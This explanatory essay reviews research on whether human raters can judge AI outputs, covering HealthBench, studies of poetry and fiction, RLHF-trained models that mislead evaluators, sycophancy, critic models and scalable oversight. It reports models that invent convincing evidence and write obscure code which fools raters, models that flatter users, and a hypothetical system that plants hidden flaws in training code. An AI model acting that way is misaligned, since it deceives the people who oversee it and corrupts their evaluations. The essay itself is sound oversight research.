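The experts' 12% rate of invented information may be partly an artifact of the counting method, which included anything a reader could not infer from the source text. Physicians in intensive care wrote the problem lists during their normal work and knew their patients, so a true diagnosis they had learned at the bedside would count as invented if the note omitted it. Similarly, the highlights on news sites looked inaccurate because they were written for readers who had seen the headline.

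This explanation can't account for left-right mix-ups or similar slips. Physicians on duty write quickly, as the Reddit posters did, and a model that makes fewer slips can outperform them without knowing more medicine. The test therefore compares GPT-4 with the summaries hospitals produce in practice, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital that might use the model. It doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with the best summary a physician could write with more time.

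### Physicians who wrote the criteria

In 2025, Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. It comes close to directly testing whether experts judge better than they write. The team had 262 physicians write the criteria for a good reply to each conversation. A criterion might award points for advising emergency care, or deduct them for recommending an unsafe dose. A language model checks each reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

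The team also had physicians write replies without seeing any AI output, and these scored below the models' replies. The researchers then gave other physicians several replies written by OpenAI's models of September 2024 and asked them to write the best reply they could. These physicians improved on the models' replies. When the team repeated this with models from April 2025, the physicians' versions scored no better than the replies they had started from.

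Physicians as a group could thus describe a better reply than they wrote when working alone. They could also find and fix faults in the older models' replies, as the Reddit project's raters had done by editing summaries. Their edits to the newer models' replies made no measurable difference to the score.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the physicians' shortfall. A reply that is entirely correct but meets only three of eight equally weighted criteria scores 37.5%. Models tend to write long replies that cover many points, while a physician may give only the one piece of advice that matters. The physicians also could not see the criteria while writing. Physicians who edited a model's reply might likewise have earned no points for cutting something unnecessary or making the main point clearer.

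A score that stops rising means that the physicians' changes no longer earned points under criteria that other physicians had written in advance. The physicians may still be able to find faults, because the criteria can't reward an insight that none of their writers had.

### Poems and ordinary readers

Poems can't be checked for errors the way physicians can check clinical summaries. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested how ordinary readers respond to poems by a language model. They took poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary writer Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of each. They used the first poems the model produced rather than picking the best.

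In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether each poem came from a person or a machine, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In another, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and emotion, and generally rated the model's poems higher than those by the famous poets. People told that a poem was machine-made rated it lower, regardless of who wrote it.

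Porter and Machery suggest that the model's poems are easier to understand because they state a mood or theme directly, while a poem by T. S. Eliot takes effort and background knowledge. Readers may have mistaken the difficulty of a human poem for a machine's incoherence. Most participants seldom read poetry, so the result is weak evidence of how poets or critics would rate the same poems.

### Fiction in the style of known authors

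In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had expert and lay readers judge the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of prize-winning authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers received a description of the author's style, 20 sample passages and an outline of what should happen, and had no time limit.

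GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and model passages without knowing which was which. Readers chose the better-written passage and, with the original author's text for reference, the one closer to the author's style.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the models to write the passages from these descriptions. This fine-tuning used imitation, without preference comparisons. The researchers excluded the passages that the MFA writers had to emulate from the training data.

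Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which look larger than the underlying win rates. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice between two, each is the inverse of the other, so with a win rate p the ratio is

odds ratio = ( p / (1 − p) )²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to a win rate of 74%, and does not mean that the model was chosen eight times as often. The table converts all the ratios to win rates this way.

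| Readers | Prompted models, style | Prompted models, quality | Fine-tuned models, style | Fine-tuned models, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

With prompting alone, the MFA writers clearly preferred the human passages on quality, while general readers preferred the model's. After the model was fine-tuned on the authors' books, both groups preferred its passages, though the MFA writers' preference on quality was narrow, with an uncertainty range of roughly 52% to 63%.

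Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models had a win rate above 50% on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. The count includes all 24 people who judged each pair, and 21 of them were general readers, so it mostly reflects general readers' taste.

The models learned from the work of celebrated novelists and beat talented younger MFA writers who were imitating those novelists. Nobody had readers choose between the models' passages and the novelists' own, so the results do not show that readers would prefer the models to the novelists. The passages were also short, and the researchers acknowledge that the models they tested could not sustain plot and theme over thousands of words.

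### Why the choice of raters changes the winner

Careless reading cannot explain why general readers preferred the prompted models on quality. If some had judged like the MFA writers and the rest had chosen at random, the models' win rate would have been between 27% and 50%. It was 57%, so some general readers must have preferred the models' writing. The preference was weak, however, and two general readers chose the same passage only about 55% of the time, close to the agreement rate for the news summaries by freelancers and Instruct Davinci.

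The researchers' analysis of style suggests that the MFA writers may have disliked prose that seemed machine-written. A program that detects machine-written text flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages and 3% of the fine-tuned models'. The MFA writers were much less likely to choose passages with higher detection scores, while general readers were far less sensitive to the score. Fine-tuning mostly removed the link between detection score and preference.

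Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and the MFA writers' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%. Most of the link remains unexplained. The MFA writers may have objected to other habits of the prompted models, or they may have recognized a machine's style and marked it down for that reason, in which case they were partly judging who wrote the passage.

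A phrase is a cliché only to someone who has seen it many times. A smooth, emotionally explicit paragraph may move a person who reads a few novels a year but strike a writer who has read hundreds of student stories as a stock device. Porter and Machery's account of poetry is similar, since the difficulty that puts off casual readers is part of what experienced readers look for. In both studies, the groups of raters wanted different things from the text, and neither was simply mistaken.

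For a tax calculation or a list of diagnoses, by contrast, expert and lay raters disagree partly because experts know more. An accountant is right to reject a spreadsheet with a wrong total, even if a lay reader who missed the error prefers it for its layout. Both effects could contribute to the split between professional translators and other annotators in the translation results.

A developer who trained a model on the general readers' choices in this study would have pushed it further towards the prompted style, while using the MFA writers' choices would have pushed it away. General readers are also much easier to recruit, and they may be the better guide to what sells. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI's.

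The MFA writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, especially on the quality of the fine-tuned models' passages. In those comparisons, two MFA writers chose the same passage about 84% of the time, and the models won 58% overall. The MFA writers therefore mostly shared a view of which passage was better, unlike the news-summary raters, whose opposite tastes produced a tie.

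## When raters approve more and answers are no more correct

On tasks with an answer key, unlike fiction writing, researchers can check whether outputs that win more approval are also correct more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). After the models were trained with RLHF, people approved more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct, and people made more mistakes in judging them. A later examination of the researchers' code weakens part of this result.

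### Questions and programs with known answers

The first task was reading comprehension. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and offered two answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answers. The second task was to write a Python program that solves an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

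The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task by imitation, then trained it further with PPO. They used three different rewards:

- for reading, a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers to such questions, which those people had given without a time limit
- for reading, a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public choose between two models' replies
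- for programming, a simple substitute for a human rater, which rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests

The substitute was needed because there was no large enough collection of human verdicts on programs. In a pilot, people judged a program mostly by writing two or three simple tests. The substitute's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

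To judge the reading answers, the team hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or students. After each had judged ten practice arguments, the team dropped the least accurate, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. To judge the programs, the team kept 10 of 20 experienced Python programmers, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering.

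Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on tests they wrote. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators had time to read only about a fifth of it. Correct verdicts earned more money, $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading questions. For each task, evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after the training, without knowing which version had produced them. Nobody saw the same question twice.

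### More approval, worse judgement

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Change in correctness, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 | Little change | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
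| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | Little change | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, and the error rate is the share of their verdicts that were wrong. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The figures that Wen and colleagues give for the Chatbot Arena reward show where the extra approval came from. Let A be the share of all answers that were right and approved, B the share that were wrong and approved, and C the share that were right and rejected. Approval is A + B, the error rate is B + C, and correctness is A + C. The changes are therefore

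A + B: +9.4, B + C: +7.4, A + C: −1.8

Solving these gives +0.1 for A, +9.3 for B and −1.9 for C. Almost all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

With the other reading reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. Before training, their error rates were 41% to 43%, not much better than chance. Three minutes was evidently too little time to check most answers, and training removed the little ability evaluators had to judge them.

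The researchers tested whether the result came from a few gullible evaluators or from less effort on the later outputs, and found little support for either explanation. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of individual evaluators on the reading tasks and for nine of the ten on programming. Evaluators used the full three minutes on both sets of reading answers. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

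In a further run, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct outputs. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the models' arguments were unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure. A developer who tracked only approval would have missed this improvement and mistaken the earlier rise in approval for one.

### Why the evaluators missed the errors

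The models invented evidence both before and after this training, but the earlier inventions were less convincing and sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. On one question about open-access journals, the later model supported its wrong answer with detailed, invented statistics about national economies, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The earlier arguments also contradicted themselves more often, for example by starting in favor of one answer and ending in favor of the other, which made them easy to reject.

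Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own short tests instead of reading through the code. In one pair of incorrect programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests, and its clear structure made the error easy for evaluators to find. The later one passed only 26.8% of them but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

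Reading a few samples was enough to reveal that the 2019 summarizer copied sentences. Wen and colleagues warn that this safeguard may fail here because developers can be fooled too. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models Wen and colleagues studied.

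### Missing passages in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in this work's code while trying to build on it, and describe them in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they repeated the training for the reading task, the model settled on one answer, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. Even the published imitation-trained version chose B 88.5% of the time.

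They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened version. The reward models did not receive the passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Neither the model in training nor its reward model could usually tell which answer was right, so training could mostly improve only how persuasive the argument was.

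Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer language model that could process longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance for two answers. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

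Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their rerun, so nobody knows whether people would also have approved more of the better-informed model's wrong answers. They did not rerun the programming experiment either. Its code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense, unreadable programs, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

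*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend shortening the texts by saying that popular training software commonly does so, though the richest laboratories can probably avoid it. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is better, because raters often do judge claims they cannot check. But the 2024 paper mentioned neither decision and presented its method as standard practice.

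The reading experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a reward cannot measure correctness, but weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training uses such a reward. The evaluators' mistakes are informative either way, because they had the passage, a financial incentive and a clear question, and still approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers.

### Confidence and length

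Raters also reward qualities unrelated to correctness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different faults lower a text's overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also preferred the models' texts to the human-written reference texts.

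Raters' marks for specific errors depended on their general impressions of a text. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that responded to a different request. These texts were irrelevant, but they were no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradict themselves. The crowdworkers nevertheless marked them down for both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of a text and that this opinion influences how they judge its details.

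To study the effect of confidence, the researchers instructed models to write some texts cautiously and others assertively, without showing crowdworkers the instructions. They also checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed many of the factual errors the researchers found, especially in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more. Training a model on these judgments would penalize the more accurate style.

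Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this does not show that confidence caused the higher scores. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on many human comparisons, was more assertive than other models whose texts received the same quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness. The evidence is only preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

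Raters also favor longer text, as they did with the Reddit summaries. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a reward model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led a language model to write longer and worse answers.

### Agreement, and an update that OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found this tendency across models trained on human preferences. In the comparisons Anthropic collected for its helpful and harmless assistant, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against a reward model trained on preferences sometimes made replies less truthful and more agreeable. Later studies cited in the paper found that some models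 complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and that some sided with whichever party's account of a moral conflict they were given.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after users had rated it favorably. The update flattered people so much that it became unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew it that month.

The users who rate a chatbot's replies differ from the paid raters in most of the experiments described so far. Users judge replies about their own plans, arguments or work and have a personal reason to enjoy praise, while a contractor judges replies to somebody else's questions and usually works from written criteria. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction when they defend the 2024 paper's general concern. They accept that training on people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has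 already happened in products, but through feedback from users rather than hired annotators. The GPT-4o episode is therefore stronger evidence about users' ratings than about the controlled comparisons behind the Reddit summarizer or InstructGPT.

### Model-written criticism of summaries

Models can help raters judge answers. If an error is hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out, a model can search for errors and the rater can check each one. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge.

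In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether model-written criticisms help people find faults in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a model to imitate criticisms that people had written of such summaries. Labelers then listed as many faults as they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some that the researchers had asked them to write with a flaw that would be hard to detect.

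With help, labelers found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. If the extra faults were real, the unaided labelers had rated the model's work too highly.

Labelers found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether the criticisms of those summaries were valid.

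| On the deliberately misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary, by implication | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Help increased valid and invalid criticisms by about the same proportion, so labelers did not become noticeably more gullible. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

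Saunders and colleagues also found that people judged the model's criticisms helpful less often than human-written ones. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty did. However, models could often identify a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing as the models grew. The researchers first tried to help people choose between two outputs, the judgment used in preference training, but found that task harder to work with and switched to finding faults.

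### Critics for code

Two years later, OpenAI tested the idea on realistic programming tasks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write reviews pointing out errors in code written by ChatGPT.

The researchers trained the critic on comparisons, so it could have learned to write reviews that merely look good. To prevent this, they had contractors add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, describe each bug, and then rank several reviews of the altered code. The contractors knew what was wrong, so they could tell whether a review had found it. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

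Contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data wrote the human reviews used for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They compared reviews without knowing who had written them, and nobody rated their own.

Contractors preferred the model's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a person had already caught, and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The model also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. This count of known bugs is a firmer measure than the preference figures, which have the weaknesses of any win rate over human-written text. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human shortfall mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty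 of some of the bugs. They say that some people could surely outperform the model.

The model also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A false alarm takes up the rater's time and could lead them to mark down good code. Reviews with more claims pointed out more real bugs but also included more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by choosing among many candidate reviews, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

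Contractors who started from the model's review did better than contractors or the model working alone. They often deleted comments they disagreed with and seldom added their own. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as the model's and much more thorough than reviews people wrote unaided. They contained fewer false alarms than the model's reviews but more than the human ones.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on a large set of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. Where the critic reported a problem, people checked the answer again using its review, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person re-rating answers rated flawless, without a review, gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because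 the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out. A persuasive but mistaken review could also have lowered some ratings. Still, even a modest number of such faults means the original ratings trained the model to repeat errors.

These experiments do not test whether raters who catch more bugs will produce a better model, which is the step that matters most for preference training. McAleese and colleagues assume that they will. Training one model with assisted comparisons and another without would have tested this, but it was too expensive. They also warn that a critic may replace some human biases with new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse. The code samples were also short, unlike the large, many-file programs that today's systems work on.

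Instead of relying on a single critic, two models can argue for opposing answers. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments in which judges who had not read the stories they were asked about tended to be more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. The questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues later used. Persuasiveness helped in the debates because each model had an opponent with an incentive to expose its mistakes, whereas Wen's evaluators saw only one argument.

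Wen and colleagues note that most research on assisting raters does not test the methods on errors that mislead people. The 2022 work on summaries with planted flaws is an exception. In a small recent example, a reader who commented on the Chandna critique had Anthropic's model Fable 5 look for bugs in the original researchers' code. The model's output listed the shortened texts and a few possible errors in the reinforcement learning step, which the reader had not checked.

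## What a win over human texts implies about the raters' judgement

People often take a win rate above 50% to mean that a model has surpassed people. That could mean any of these:

- A: In the raters' opinion, the model writes better than the reference writers did.
- B: The model writes better than the raters themselves could.
- C: The model's texts are better in ways that the raters can't recognize.

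The win rate measures how often raters preferred the model's texts to the particular human texts in the comparison. It can therefore change when the writers get more time or clearer instructions, as it did for news summaries.

Testing B requires the raters to write texts too, under fair conditions. Stiennon and colleagues never asked their raters to write whole summaries, so their 70% win rate doesn't show that the model wrote better than its raters could. WebGPT's test came closer because its demonstrators and raters came from the same group of contractors, but the model made 64 attempts at each question and the demonstrators made one. The fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues came closest. Its MFA writers compared the fine-tuned models' passages with passages by others in their group, and narrowly preferred the models' on quality. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can write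 short passages in a given author's style better than its judges can, in the judges' own opinion.

A win rate doesn't by itself show which writer is more accurate. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of factual questions correctly and the human writers answer 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the model is correct in 36% of pairs, and only the person in 6%. Someone with an answer key who flips a coin for the remaining pairs would choose the model's answer 65% of the time. Raters who can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones would choose it 50% of the time. If they picked the correct answer 60% of the time when only one was correct, the win rate would be 53%. If they shared a misconception and picked the correct answer only 40% of the time in such pairs, it would be 47%, and the model would lose despite being more accurate.

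Training on raters' comparisons can improve a quality they can't perceive, but only if that quality tends to accompany something they do notice.

Models can surpass human judgement when the reward doesn't depend on people's opinions. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It probably makes moves that even top players couldn't reliably recognize as good, but wins and losses give a precise signal for training it.

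C also assumes that raters can be wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence about a fact, or, as representatives of the wider population, have some authority to decide how a system should behave. If general readers have the authority to decide which poem is more enjoyable, they cannot be wrong about it. On a question of tax law, they can only provide evidence, and Coyne says that this usually requires knowledge or expertise.

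### The case that judging is easier

Raters can train a model to write better than they do only if they can judge work they couldn't produce. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. "Easier" can mean with less labor or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, users can train agents to solve tasks that the users couldn't solve themselves. They only have to recognize a good result, and the training algorithm works out which actions led to it. Training a model to copy demonstrations requires people who already know which actions to take, and such a model seldom goes far beyond human performance.

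Leike and colleagues note that the assumption that answers are easier to evaluate than to produce fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging whether "yes" is right means answering the question. They argue that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to write. But in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved most of the trained model's wrong answers even though each came with an argument.

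Leike again defended the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which discusses OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do AI safety research and people evaluate it. He notes that spectators can follow a sport they couldn't play well, and that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one. He also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

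The committees' 77% agreement is less impressive if the conference rejects most papers, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Still, the reviewers evidently learned something about a paper in about 1% of the time it took to write.

Leike also gives cases where judging work is harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Buyers without laboratory equipment can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what it claims, and he says poor products often flood such markets. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know this was possible would approve the training code.

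### Wentworth's counterexample

John Wentworth argues that judging work is not easier in general than producing it. His example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Almost any programmer can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, such as equations and passwords, which are not representative of tasks as a whole.

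One commenter on the post argued that someone who delegates work doesn't have to evaluate everything anyone might submit. If a customer asks for a program that stops and receives one they can't analyze, they can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answered that this fails if the supplier is trying to get past the check, because they will look for work that seems clear to the evaluator but is faulty. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

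The commenter conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But a particular weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. The commenter had looked at entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behavior and thought laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks when shown them. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same argument about bugs. Another commenter objected that confirming one problem is different from knowing that none remain.

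If someone tells a rater that a report misquotes a figure, the rater can check the figure. But to confirm that the report omits nothing important, the rater would have to know everything that belonged in it. Model-written criticism therefore helps most with specific errors that the rater can check.

### Buyers who don't know what to look for

Wentworth later argued that most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano come from this question. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Christiano thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy, so people can delegate much AI safety work to AI. Wentworth expects people to delegate badly because they often don't know what they want or what to look for. He thinks that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason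 to fix faults that don't affect what people buy.

Choosing a fridge is one of his examples. If an AI gave him a supposed proof that one fridge was the best for him, he couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to know whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. One commenter, by contrast, mostly discovered clever features in popular products. They also pointed out that a buyer with little time can gain a lot from delegating, even if a closer study would find improvements.

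Raters may prefer a text that they could not have written and still miss its faults, just as people buy fridges that they could never have built and may not notice the faults in them. Preference training improves the qualities that raters notice, much as competition for buyers improves the features that buyers compare. Disagreement over how far to trust raters' judgement matters most when the faults they miss are serious.

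A task can also be easy to judge in one respect and hard in another. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, and says this difference has become important now that reinforcement learning works more generally. His examples include a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though people can quickly check that it works properly. Checking that it is secure is harder, as Wentworth's exchange showed.

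### Helping people judge

Christiano and others expect training on people's approval to keep working if developers can improve people's ability to evaluate. Leike and colleagues describe a method called recursive reward modeling, in which people train an agent on a task they can judge, then use it to help them judge a harder one. Christiano has also proposed an idealized arrangement called HCH, in which a person does a little of the work and passes the remaining questions to several AI assistants. Each assistant does the same until the questions are small enough to answer directly.

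Wentworth objects that HCH repeats the problems of delegation at every level. Dividing up work can also lose details between levels, as it probably did in OpenAI's book summaries.

Leike's 2022 defense requires the method to work only long enough for people to supervise AI systems doing much of the research on AI safety. He also considers cases where a model is right but can't give evidence that a person could evaluate, such as a system that accurately predicts a drug's effects without being able to explain them. For code, he proposes rejecting any work without evidence, even if it would have been correct. People would then have to use a less efficient solution or do the task themselves.

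### Training with non-experts and checking with experts

Cotra says that the Reddit summarizer outperformed its reference writers but didn't really exceed what its raters could evaluate. To go further, she proposed "sandwiching", which means choosing a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group would try to get the model to perform as well as it would if the more capable group had trained it. For example, people who can't program might train a coding model, with software engineers providing the standard for comparison. The less capable group could use other models to explain technical terms or divide the problem among several people.

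One reply to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* warned that a project judged entirely by human feedback would probably produce something that looks good to its supervisors without being good. Experts are there to catch this, but they must stay out of the training. If they helped, the result would no longer show what non-experts can achieve alone.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version of this test at Anthropic. They hired ten people through the data-labeling company Surge AI and assigned five to each of two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, which has exam questions from high school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question. Participants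 answered questions both alone and while chatting freely with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

With the assistant, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. They must have gained from the assistant's knowledge while rejecting enough of its mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that help can extend people's judgement beyond what they know. But it didn't test whether such help improves training, because the participants didn't train the model and an answer key took the place of experts.

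The sample was also very small. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group because those two did much better than the rest. Without help, they scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, compared with 57% and 49% for the others, and they outperformed the model's best result. Leaving them out fits the design, which requires people who know less than the model, but the reported gains therefore describe only eight people.

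Wen and colleagues also took their reading questions from QuALITY, but in their study, training a model for evaluators' approval made the evaluators worse at spotting wrong answers. Bowman's participants could question the assistant, and nobody had trained it to persuade them on these questions. Non-experts might therefore lose some of their advantage if the assistant were trained on their approval.

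### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a model could learn to outperform a supervisor whose labels contain errors. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

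The models ranged over seven orders of magnitude in the amount of computation used for pretraining. The researchers measured how much of the difference between the small model and the best case the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best case − supervisor)

If the supervisor were right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the best case 90%, the student would have recovered half of the difference between the supervisor and the best case. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of this difference, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions. Strong models also outperformed their supervisors on chess puzzles.

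Burns and colleagues explain this by what the strong model learned in pretraining. Weak labels don't have to teach it a new ability if they can draw out one it already has. Preference training seems to draw on a model's ability to summarize in a similar way.

The method worked particularly poorly when the student had to serve as a reward model for ChatGPT, the task closest to preference training. The researchers concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. None of their improvements helped in every setting.

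They also describe two ways their test may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably know human behavior well, including human mistakes, so they may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students had also seen a great deal of human-level work in pretraining, whereas there may be no such examples of abilities beyond any person's.

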